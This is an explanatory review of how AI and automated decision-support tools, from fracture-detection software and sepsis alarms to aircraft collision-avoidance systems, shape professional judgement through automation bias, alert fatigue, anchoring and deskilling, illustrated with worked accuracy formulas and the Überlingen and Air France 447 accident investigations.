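# How AI Decision-Support Tools Change Professional Judgement: Unintended Consequences and How to Evaluate Them

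## Decision-support tools and how their advice enters professional work

A decision-support tool is software that advises or warns a professional about a case, while the professional makes the final decision. One example is software that looks for broken bones on X-rays. Doctors, pilots, fingerprint examiners and intelligence analysts all work with such tools. The advice can improve their decisions, but it can also change how they search, what they notice and which skills they keep up, often in ways nobody planned.

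A doctor at an urgent care centre opens an X-ray of the painful wrist of a patient who fell on an outstretched hand. A copy of the image has a box around the scaphoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb. Two commercial products, BoneView and RBfracture, draw a solid box around a detected fracture and a dashed box around a possible one, according to *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of scaphoid fractures* (Hernáiz Ferrer, Bortolotto and colleagues, 2025). In the version of BoneView that *An overview of the performance of AI in fracture detection* covers, a dashed box means a confidence of 50–89% and a solid box means 90% or more. Below 50% the software draws no box, so it leaves a suspicious line that scores 49% unmarked, as it would a healthy bone.

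The doctor looks inside the box the software has drawn and sees nothing wrong. The doctor can treat the wrist as broken, order a CT scan, or decide that the box is a mistake and send the patient home. The X-ray may not settle the matter, because up to a fifth of scaphoid fractures may be invisible on the first images, Hernáiz Ferrer and colleagues note, and a missed one can fail to heal or cause part of the bone to die. A specialist will eventually write a definitive report, but this can take days or weeks, according to clinical experts who advised on *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), guidance from NICE, which assesses health technologies for the National Health Service in England. NICE therefore wants each centre to have a protocol for cases where the professional and the software disagree. The doctor also has a decision to make when the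 software draws no box but the wrist hurts where scaphoid fractures usually hurt.

The fracture software is decision support because it advises a doctor rather than acting alone. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an autonomous system that screens people with diabetes for damage to the retina. No specialist reads the images again at the point of care, so the software's errors pass straight into the screening result. With the fracture software, a person comes between the software's output and the final result, and British radiation regulations require a trained person to evaluate every X-ray.

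In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a related distinction in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), between software that informs or influences a clinician's decision and software meant to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. To be exempt from regulation as a medical device, a tool must be of the first kind and must let the clinician independently review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA considers that tools for urgent decisions fail the second condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Software that analyses medical images is regulated as a device in any case. The exemption is therefore much narrower than the usual meaning of decision support, which includes both the fracture box and the urgent alarm.

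How much control a professional keeps over the final decision also varies. A doctor who puts a cast on every wrist the tool has boxed, and discharges every patient without a box, formally makes the decision but in practice follows the tool.

### Forms of advice and when they arrive

Alerts give advice by interrupting a professional's work. One FDA example is a flag for low potassium or magnesium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. It appears after the doctor has chosen the drug and before the patient takes it. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has no such fixed place in the work. It goes off when a patient's measurements cross some limit, which may be hours before anyone has thought of infection or an hour after the nurse has started the antibiotics. An alarm that comes too late to change anything still counts as correct in the software's statistics.

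An image mark, like the box on the wrist, shows the user where to look, and the user judges what is there. In colonoscopy, the mark appears on live video while the doctor is still steering the instrument, so the doctor searches and takes advice at the same time.

A risk score is a number, such as a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke. It doesn't show users where to look, and someone has to decide how high it must be before they act. Once a hospital sets that threshold and attaches an alarm to it, the score becomes an alert. The FDA treats a prediction of cardiovascular risk over the next 24 hours more strictly than a longer-range prediction from the same data.

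Cockpit commands specify an action. When two aircraft come too close, the onboard collision-avoidance system instructs the crew to climb or descend. The pilots have a few seconds to respond and usually cannot verify the command by looking out of the window. Airlines train them to follow it at once, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, so safety depends heavily on the command being right.

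Some tools give professionals a ranked list of candidates at the start of their work. A fingerprint database returns the stored prints most similar to one from a crime scene, ranked by similarity, and an examiner compares them one by one. Analysts who search for a face or a suspicious payment work through similar lists. The order suggests which candidates are most likely to match, but the true match may not be on the list.

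A language model can supply text at any point in a professional's work, such as a draft to edit, a list of possible diagnoses, or an answer to a question asked after the professional has reached a view. FDA's examples include software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation, which the clinician then revises and finalises. Sánchez suggests that such text is harder to check than a marked region on an image. A radiologist can inspect the region with little effort, whereas checking a fluent diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. He presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested.

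*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* sets out radiology's terms for the order in which the radiologist and the software read an image. When the software is a second reader, the radiologist reads the image alone and then reviews it with the software's results. When it is a concurrent reader, the results are available throughout. When it is a first reader, the radiologist examines only what the software has picked out. *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* explains that first reading saves the most work but needs the most accurate software, because nobody looks for what the software has missed. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, most commercial products for chest imaging have been validated only for second or concurrent reading.

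Professionals may not consult a tool in the order its protocol prescribes. *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs* describes a hospital where the software attaches its result to a copy of each X-ray, which any physician involved can open. A physician who opens the marked copy first is using the software as a concurrent reader instead of a second reader, and the hospital may never know. NICE suggests that professionals interpret the X-ray before viewing the software's result, to limit over-reliance.

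### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Three proportions describe how often a tool is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. Users experience this last proportion, because a nurse who hears an alarm does not yet know which patients are ill.

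Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, and its alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The alarm goes off for 80% of the 20 patients with sepsis, giving 16 true alarms, and for 10% of the 980 patients without it, giving 98 false ones. Of the 114 alarms, 16 are right, so the positive predictive value is about 14%. Staff see about six false alarms for every true one, even though the tool's sensitivity (80%) and specificity (90%) both sound good.

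The cause is the rarity of sepsis. With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence *p* (the share of patients who have the condition), the positive predictive value is

*Se* × *p* / [*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)].

On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same tool would raise 160 true and 80 false alarms, so two in three alarms would be correct. A tool's predictive value therefore depends on how common the condition is where the tool is used. Test sets in which the condition is much more common than in practice overstate it.

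Overall accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is an even worse guide. In the example it is 898 out of 1,000, or about 90%. A tool that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate but would miss every patient it was meant to find.

Most tools calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the 20 septic patients but causes more false alarms among the 980 patients without sepsis, and raising it does the reverse. The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed case is than a needless interruption, which can't be determined from statistics alone.

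### From the tool's accuracy to the user's

None of these figures measures the accuracy of the professional who uses the tool. Assisted performance is how well the professional does with the tool's advice, and unassisted performance is how well the same professional does without it. The difference between the two depends on what happens when the professional and the tool disagree.

In an invented example, a doctor reads X-rays of 100 broken wrists and 100 healthy ones. Without software, the doctor finds 70 of the fractures and wrongly calls 5 healthy wrists broken. The software finds 80 fractures, 60 that the doctor also finds and 20 that the doctor misses. It also wrongly marks fractures on 10 healthy wrists, all of which the doctor reads correctly alone.

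| What the doctor does | Fractures found (of 100) | Healthy wrists called broken (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 70 | 5 |
| Follows the software every time | 80 | 10 |
| Calls a fracture if either one finds it | 90 | 15 |
| Calls a fracture only if both find it | 60 | 0 |
| Keeps own findings, accepts correct boxes, rejects wrong ones | 90 | 5 |

The software is the same in every row, with a sensitivity of 80%, but the doctor's assisted sensitivity ranges from 60% to 90%. Treating every patient flagged by either the doctor or the software gives a sensitivity of 90%, but puts ten more healthy patients in plaster. The last row avoids this unnecessary treatment, but it requires the doctor to tell 20 correct boxes from 10 wrong ones on images where the doctor saw no fracture when reading alone.

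Over-reliance is following wrong advice. Suppose a tool draws boxes around suspected fractures. A doctor over-relies on it by treating a healthy wrist because the tool drew a box there. The doctor also over-relies by dropping a correct finding because it has no box, since a missing box implies that nothing is there. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice, such as a box around a real fracture.

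Both terms describe how the advice turned out and imply no blame. A nurse who dismissed all 114 sepsis alarms would be right 98 times and under-rely 16 times, while a nurse who acted on all of them would over-rely 98 times. To judge how well staff use a tool, a hospital therefore has to know which alarms were right, not just how often staff agreed with them.

Small design features can change how well people perform with a tool. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), on software that marks radiology images, lists several: when the marks appear, their size and shape, how close they are to the abnormality, how many there are, and whether the user knows which abnormalities the software can mark. Changing any of these could alter how well clinicians read images with the software, even if the software's own sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers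 compare clinicians reading with the software against a control, generally clinicians reading without it.

Unassisted performance can also change. Users may substitute the tool's output for their own search (automation bias) or habitually dismiss alerts (alert fatigue). Over a longer time, they may lose a skill because they use it less, which Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) call deskilling in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*. A doctor's unassisted score from before the software was introduced may then overstate how well the same doctor would do if the software failed today.

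### Kinds of evidence

To judge whether advice helped in a case, an observer needs to know the right answer and what the professional would have decided without the tool. Observers seldom know both outside an experiment, and each research method makes up for a different part of the missing information.

Accident investigators reconstruct a single failure in detail, which can reveal how advice and judgement interacted but not how often the same thing happens. Experimenters choose cases with known answers and decide in advance which advice will be wrong, so they can count over-reliance directly. However, their participants may see wrong advice far more often than they would at work, and no patient is at risk. Studies that take the tool away measure what users can still do without it after a period of use. Records from routine use cover many real decisions, often with no independent check on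 who was right. Randomised trials give the tool to one group and withhold it from another, which shows its average effect, though Sánchez points out that they are usually designed to detect benefit and seldom to detect harm. Researchers who observe and interview people at work can find out, for instance, whether doctors open the marked X-ray first, but they cannot measure the consequences.

Sánchez declines to combine the evidence on harm into a single estimate, because the studies concern different mechanisms and use different designs. The amount of harm also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose that users follow wrong advice 60% of the time. They would be misled in 20% of cases in an experiment where a third of the advice is wrong, but in 1.2% of cases in a hospital where 2% is wrong. If users check less carefully when errors are rare, the 60% figure would not apply to the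 hospital either.

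## Theory: how advice changes the way people judge

People may check a machine less carefully as its errors become rarer. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined this problem in industrial plants and cockpits. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong. The operator then has little routine work to practise on but needs more skill than before, because the plant is already behaving abnormally when they have to take over.

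Bainbridge distinguished several things operators lose when they monitor a process instead of controlling it by hand. One is the skill of judging how hard and when to act. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may cause the same swings after taking over, and then can't easily tell whether they come from the fault or from clumsy control. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also lose track of the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

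Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has no good standard for judging those decisions.

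Decision support differs from the automated plants Bainbridge described because the professional still decides every case. A doctor who reads each X-ray before opening the software's marked copy gets nearly as much practice as without the software, but one who looks only inside the boxes the software draws is closer to the plant operator. Bainbridge also considered computers that give advice, and expected people who follow it to respond more slowly and get no practice in working out what to do.

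If lack of practice causes the loss, people who often have to intervene should keep their skills. Bainbridge argued that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. Her account would be doubtful if people who almost never intervened took over as competently as those who intervened daily. Evidence from aviation supports only part of her account. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

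### Attention, complacency and automation bias

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains both by how people divide their attention.

Suppose a doctor uses prescribing software that warns of dangerous drug combinations. At first the doctor also checks each combination in a drug reference, and the software is right every time. The doctor stops checking and turns their attention to other work. Months later, the software fails to warn about a dangerous combination and the doctor prescribes it, which is an omission error. Or the software warns of a danger that doesn't exist and the doctor withdraws a drug the patient needs, which is a commission error.

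In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues study the first failure after a long run of correct advice. They distinguish wrong advice, which they link to automation bias, from missing advice, which they link to complacency. The distinction matters in design because missing advice gives the user nothing to examine, whereas a wrong warning at least points to a drug or a place on an image.

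Professional experience may offer little protection against complacency. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe it as partly "learned carelessness" and argue that experts are no safer from it than amateurs. Seeing a tool succeed repeatedly teaches experts and novices the same carelessness.

Missing an error does not prove complacency, however. A doctor who sensibly checks one recommendation in ten will miss most of the tool's errors. An observer cannot call this complacent without knowing how often the tool is wrong, how serious its errors are and what else the doctor could have done with the time.

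If the attention account is right, people who follow wrong advice have skipped the evidence against it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, tested this by recording when participants opened drug references. Fewer participants opened the relevant references when the software was wrong than when they had no software, and those who spent less time on the references made more errors. These results fit the account, though carelessness might also explain why people who read less made more errors. If participants had read the references in full and still followed the wrong advice, the fault would have been in how they weighed the evidence.

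### The cost of checking

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. Many researchers went further and held that automation bias occurs only under such conditions. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies published between 1983 and 2015, six of them in health care, and rated how hard the automation's output was to verify in each task. They found automation bias among people with a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the output was hard to verify. Their evidence is incomplete because few of the studies tested statistically whether people erred more with the automation than in a control condition.

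A person can be undistracted and still not check, if checking takes too much effort. The trade-off can be written down. Let *a* be the share of the tool's advice that is right, *q* the chance that a check exposes wrong advice, *L* the harm that catching an error prevents, and *k* the cost of one check, in the same units as *L*. A check is worth making when

(1 − *a*) × *q* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and exposes half of the errors. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, a user finds one error in every 20 checks, or 40 minutes of checking. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, finding one takes 200 checks, or nearly seven hours. Each check is therefore less worthwhile with the better tool, and the user sees fewer reminders that the tool can be wrong.

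The inequality also suggests which cases are most dangerous. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues, who report that automation bias is most pronounced in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and where the interface encourages users to accept advice without justifying it. A check is less likely to settle an ambiguous case, so *q* is low. Time pressure raises *k* because checking takes time away from other urgent work.

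For some tools, checking the output properly takes as much work as doing the job alone. Bainbridge described an experiment by Ephrath in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made every decision and then also had to check the computer's answer. She concluded that if people have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods, and work at a speed, that they can follow, even if other methods are technically more efficient. Janhonen and colleagues similarly argue that an opaque medical algorithm is "decision substitution", however it is labelled, if no clinician could assess the factors behind its recommendation in the time available.

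If people over-rely on advice because checking it takes effort, they should do so less when checks are easier and more when their work is harder or busier. The evidence so far is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which, contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither more complex prescribing tasks nor interruptions changed how often participants made automation-bias errors. The paper also notes that interventions aimed at verification have had little success. Both findings count against a simple version of the theory but don't refute it, because a complex prescription may take no longer to look up than a simple one, and telling people to check more doesn't make checking easier.

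### Anchoring on the first suggestion

People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, even when they examine the evidence afterwards. Psychologists call this anchoring. It differs from automation bias, in which people rely on the tool's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. An anchored doctor may read the whole record and still end up too close to the software's answer.

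A doctor working alone might put a patient's chance of a blood clot in the lung at 20%, while the software puts it at 60%. If the software is about as reliable as the doctor and draws on different information, an answer near 40% is a reasonable compromise, so moving towards the advice does not prove bias. But doctors who see the software's number first might settle on 50%, while doctors who first write down their own estimate settle on 35%. Both groups end up with the same information, and only the order differs. The doctors who saw 60% first may have looked for signs of a clot, found some (such as breathlessness, which is common in many illnesses), and stopped before considering the reasons for doubt.

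An experimenter can test for anchoring by showing everyone the same cases and the same advice, and randomising only the timing of the advice. If the timing doesn't change people's answers, anchoring doesn't explain the tool's influence. The experimenter can also present the same number as a colleague's opinion. If this shifts answers as much as the tool's advice does, that would suggest that people anchor on any early suggestion and give no special weight to automated advice.

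NICE's suggestion that professionals read an X-ray before viewing the software's result follows from this mechanism. But a doctor's first impression can also be an anchor. A doctor who has just decided that there is no fracture may explain away a box that the software has correctly drawn around one.

Users can't easily notice the effect in themselves. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. They felt more confident and reported less mental effort when they used the system, even in cases where they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

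### Alert fatigue

Dismissing alerts without reading them can be a reasonable response to a tool with a low positive predictive value, even though it looks like negligence. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a sepsis alarm went off 114 times and was right 16 times. If a nurse needs five minutes to assess each patient, the 114 alarms take nine and a half hours, or about 36 minutes for each of the 16 patients with sepsis. Many hospitals would consider that a good use of time. But if staff were already treating half of those 16 patients when the alarm sounded, the time rises to about 71 minutes for each patient the alarm could help, and other patients go without care in the meantime.

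Fatigue sets in as staff learn this from experience. They assess the first alarms carefully, find nothing in six out of seven, and respond to later ones more slowly or not at all. This response fits the evidence, but it becomes dangerous when it spreads to more reliable warnings. A warning about low potassium in a patient on digoxin may nearly always deserve attention, but if it appears in the same window as dozens of trivial messages, a doctor who closes that window by reflex will miss it. Bainbridge warned of a similar problem in control rooms, where a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators rather than help them.

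The same sepsis tool can also make staff complacent. It raised no alarm for 886 patients, and 882 of them (99.5%) did not have sepsis. Staff may learn to ignore the tool's alarms but trust that a patient without one is well. The four septic patients it missed would then be at greater risk than if the hospital had no tool.

If low predictive value causes alert fatigue, removing useless alerts should make staff respond to the rest again. If they still ignore the remaining alerts, the cause is more likely to be the number of alerts, or a habit that has continued after the reason for it has gone. A high dismissal rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most of the dismissals may be correct. A lasting fall in responses to correct alerts would be better evidence.

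### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

The mechanisms so far affect how people decide while they have the tool's advice, but others change what people can do without it. An experienced radiologist who stops searching images unaided may lose some ability to do so (deskilling). A trainee who has always had the software may never acquire that ability (never-skilling), or may learn the software's mistakes as correct (mis-skilling). Suppose the software regularly misses hairline fractures in elderly patients with thin bones. A trainee who checks their own readings against its output will repeatedly see these fractures marked "no fracture" and may come to read them as normal.

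Natali and colleagues, who call never-skilling "upskilling inhibition", describe medical training as supervised practice that gradually becomes harder and more independent. A tool that supplies the answer each time can remove the difficult part of that practice. Bainbridge reported a similar concern in industry, that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have.

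To detect deskilling, researchers need to measure the same professionals' unassisted performance before and after a period of using the tool. They also need to measure colleagues who did not use it, in case everyone's performance changed for another reason, such as a different mix of patients. Stable unassisted scores over years of heavy use would be evidence against deskilling. Scores could also fall because people who expect help try less hard on the day it is missing. In that case, a few days of unassisted work would restore their scores, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

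A before-and-after test cannot detect never-skilling, because a trainee has no earlier skill to lose. For example, trainees might score 40% at the start and, after a year of training with the software, score 60% without it. That is an improvement, but similar trainees who learned without the software might have reached 75%. Only comparing the two groups at the same stage, with the tool removed, would reveal the gap. If the groups had similar scores, there would be little reason to worry about never-skilling for that tool and that skill.

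Trainees who learn from a tool that is right 95% of the time may become better readers overall and still learn to repeat its mistakes, so a good total score doesn't rule out mis-skilling. A test for mis-skilling has to include the kinds of case the tool gets wrong, and compare the trainees' mistakes on them with those of people who never used it. If the trainees' mistakes are random rather than similar to the tool's, that is evidence against mis-skilling.

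These concepts have little direct evidence behind them in medicine. The 22 papers in Natali and colleagues' systematic review are interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. They also differ on whether over-reliance causes deskilling or results from it. Both could be true, because a doctor who relies on the tool practises less, and so becomes less able to spot its errors and has more reason to rely on it.

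### A formula for assisted accuracy

A simple formula shows how these mechanisms affect results. Let *a* again be the tool's accuracy. Let *c* be the user's accuracy in cases where the tool is right, and *w* the user's accuracy in cases where it is wrong. Then

assisted accuracy = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

Take a tool that is right 90% of the time, with *c* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.25. The user gets 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all cases right with good advice and another 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5% right despite bad advice, which makes 88%. If the same user scores 80% alone, the tool helps. The break-even point is the tool accuracy at which assisted and unassisted scores are equal. With *u* for the unassisted score, it is

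*a* = (*u* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*) = (0.80 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) ≈ 0.79.

The tool does harm when its accuracy is below about 79%. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the software's accuracy might drop from 90% to 75% without anyone noticing. If users kept treating the advice as before, their score would fall to 77.5%, which is worse than if they worked alone.

The user in this example also does slightly worse than the tool, which scores 90%. The user loses 4.5 points by rejecting correct advice and gains back only 2.5 by catching wrong advice. With these values of *c* and *w*, the user and tool together beat both the user alone and the tool alone only when the tool's accuracy is between about 79% and 83%.

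A low *w* does not directly measure the damage that advice does, because the cases the tool gets wrong are often hard, and the user might have got them wrong anyway. Suppose a user working alone would score 83% on the cases the tool gets right and 53% on those it gets wrong, for an overall score of 80%. Advice then raises the first figure by 12 points to 95% and lowers the second by 28 points to 25%. Weighted by how often each kind of case occurs (90% and 10%), the gain is 10.8 points and the loss 2.8, for a net gain of 8 points.

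A designer can often raise *c* only by lowering *w*. According to a presentation on automation failure hosted by NASA, automating more of a task brings greater benefits when the system works and greater problems when it fails. Suppose a more forceful version of the tool, which gives instructions instead of suggestions, raises *c* from 0.95 to 0.97 and lowers *w* from 0.25 to 0.10. It does better than the gentler version only if the tool is right more than about 88% of the time. The presentation proposes transparency as a way to reduce the damage from failures while keeping the benefits, and labels this a "free lunch" with a question mark.

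The formula's main weakness is that it treats *c* and *w* as fixed, when both change as users gain experience of the tool. After a long run of correct advice, users check less, so *w* falls. They may also reject good advice for weeks after one conspicuous mistake, which lowers *c*. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that *c* and *w* will stay the same when it improves *a*. If an update raises the tool's accuracy from 90% to 92%, and users then catch none of its remaining errors, assisted accuracy drops from 88% to 87.4%.

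The unassisted score can also change. If years of using the tool lower the user's own accuracy from 80% to 70%, the break-even point falls from 79% to 64%. A mediocre tool then looks worth having, partly because its users have become worse at working without it.

The formula also weights all errors equally, although a missed fracture and an unnecessary plaster cast do different amounts of harm. Separate calculations for patients with and without the condition would address this. The formula ignores time saved, and it requires a known right answer, which is harder to establish when the tool's advice affects the outcomes later used to judge it (a feedback loop).

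### When following the tool is right

Always following a tool's advice can be the better policy, though much of the writing on automation bias treats agreement with a machine as suspect. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time and the user 80%, on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree on 26, and the tool will be right in 18 of those, so a user with no special information about a case should defer to it. If the user always did so, *w* would be zero, which looks like the worst possible automation bias, but accuracy would be 90%, higher than the 88% in the earlier example.

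In practice, too, a tool can be worth using despite the errors that come with it. In their systematic review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note that most research finds better overall performance with clinical decision support, but that researchers often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

The argument for deference depends on the accuracy figures holding for the case at hand. If the tool is right only 70% of the time for a particular kind of patient, the user would be right in 24 of 38 disagreements by the same calculation. The user may also have information that the tool lacks. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that rates a patient as ready to go home for physiotherapy. The patient can't walk on level ground and lives in a building with stairs up to the front door and more inside. A clinician who has asked about the patient's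 home has good reason to override the algorithm.

Losing a skill may likewise do no harm if nobody needs it any more. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also give the example of literacy, which Plato feared would weaken memory, and cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That last finding has little bearing on professional skill, and people in good cognitive health may be more likely to use technology in the first place. The calculator studies are more relevant, but a working calculator hardly ever gives a wrong answer, so students risk little by trusting it.

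Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might differ from these older tools because it takes over composing arguments as well as storing information and doing arithmetic. They call this a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support. Losing a skill matters much more when professionals need that skill to check the tool. Few doctors would miss being able to calculate a risk score by hand, but a radiologist who can no longer find a fracture unaided also can't tell when the software has missed one.

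## Accident investigations and case reports

After an accident, investigators can reconstruct what a tool displayed and what its users did. Four of the five cases here involve older automation, which follows rules written by engineers. The fifth involves machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples.

### Überlingen, 2002: two opposite instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo plane over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that warns of nearby traffic before it commands a climb or descent. The TCAS units on converging aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, which protects them only if neither crew does the opposite.

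The German accident investigation bureau reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders, radar and radio recordings in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent, which the crew begins | |
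| 33 | Copilot: "It says climb"; captain: "He is guiding us down" | | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent | |
| 13 | | Crew reports the descent by radio | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb; the descent continues | | |

The Tupolev crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute and were unsure what it would do. The controller's instruction to descend ended their uncertainty seven seconds before TCAS issued its command. BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first, which is what anchoring would predict. Only a copilot who had no duties on that flight questioned the descent.

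The Tupolev crew's rejection of the TCAS command to climb was under-reliance, but the aircraft's operating manual also partly supported it. The manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. The pilots had taken a course on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews to follow TCAS regardless of the controller.

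The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years. He was also trying to phone a nearby airport about a late arrival, and the phone system was faulty. Technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode, which removed a visual alert that would have shown him the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know the alert was missing, and his screen did not show that it was. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on his own equipment two minutes before the collision but could not get through by phone.

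Either the controller's instruction or TCAS might have been enough by itself to prevent the collision. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The US Federal Aviation Administration concludes in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. The danger came from combining the two without a clear rule about which had priority.

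A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller despite a TCAS command to climb, while the crew of the other aircraft descended as TCAS commanded. Japanese investigators recommended that pilots always follow TCAS, but the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) received the recommendations a few weeks after the Überlingen crash.

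ICAO strengthened its procedures from November 2003 to stress that pilots should follow a TCAS command and never manoeuvre against it. A new version of the TCAS software, published in 2008, could reverse its commands in more situations where one crew had moved the wrong way.

Clearer rules did not ensure compliance. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used European radar data to examine 1,176 commands that lasted at least eight seconds. According to FlightGlobal, pilots had followed only 38% correctly eight seconds after the command, and 33% of the responses were in the opposite direction. That test is strict, because a pilot who takes the expected five seconds to react needs another three to bring a level aircraft to the required rate of descent, and more if it was climbing. Compliance with some types of command was better at 12 seconds,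 but pilots often flew climb and descend commands incorrectly however long the commands lasted. The researchers did not investigate why.

### Air France 447, 2009: advice that disappeared and returned

A flight director advises the pilot but, unlike an autopilot, does not fly the aircraft. Its bars on the cockpit display show how far to raise or lower the nose and how steeply to bank. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots had to take over.

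The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The flight-director bars disappeared and reappeared several times during these events, sometimes directing the pilot to raise the nose when he needed to lower it. French investigators concluded in BEA's *Final Report* (2012) that the bars may have led the crew to think their actions were appropriate.

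The headline of AIN's news article *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) is stronger than what the investigators could establish. The flight recorder had not stored the flight director's behaviour, so they used other data to work out what the flight director's bars probably showed. They could not determine whether the pilot was looking at the bars. Following them would be a commission error, but he may have been raising the nose for another reason.

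The crew also had a correct stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds (AVweb, *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*). The pilots may have thought it was false, or taken the shaking of the aircraft for a sign of excessive speed, according to AeroSafety World (2012). The warning later became confusing because it stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the system to treat its data as valid, and could return when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

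BEA traced the accident through a sequence of failures in which the crew destabilised the flight path, did not connect the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it, and recognised the deviation late. BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, described "a crew that had not understood the situation", the German broadcaster DW reported. The sequence began with a known fault in the speed probes. Airbus and Air France had begun replacing them two days before the accident, after the European regulator had decided not to make the change mandatory.

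The accident resembles Bainbridge's account of an operator who must take over when the plant is already behaving abnormally. BEA pointed to a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, so the pilots may never have acquired the skill (never-skilling) rather than lost it (deskilling). The accident alone can't show which happened, because nobody had measured how these pilots would have coped earlier in their careers.

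The investigators made 41 recommendations, on matters including pilot training and equipment certification. In one, they asked the European regulator to review how flight-director bars return after disappearing, and whether the crew should have to switch them back on. A manual step would stop advice from reappearing automatically while the pilots were still working out what had gone wrong.

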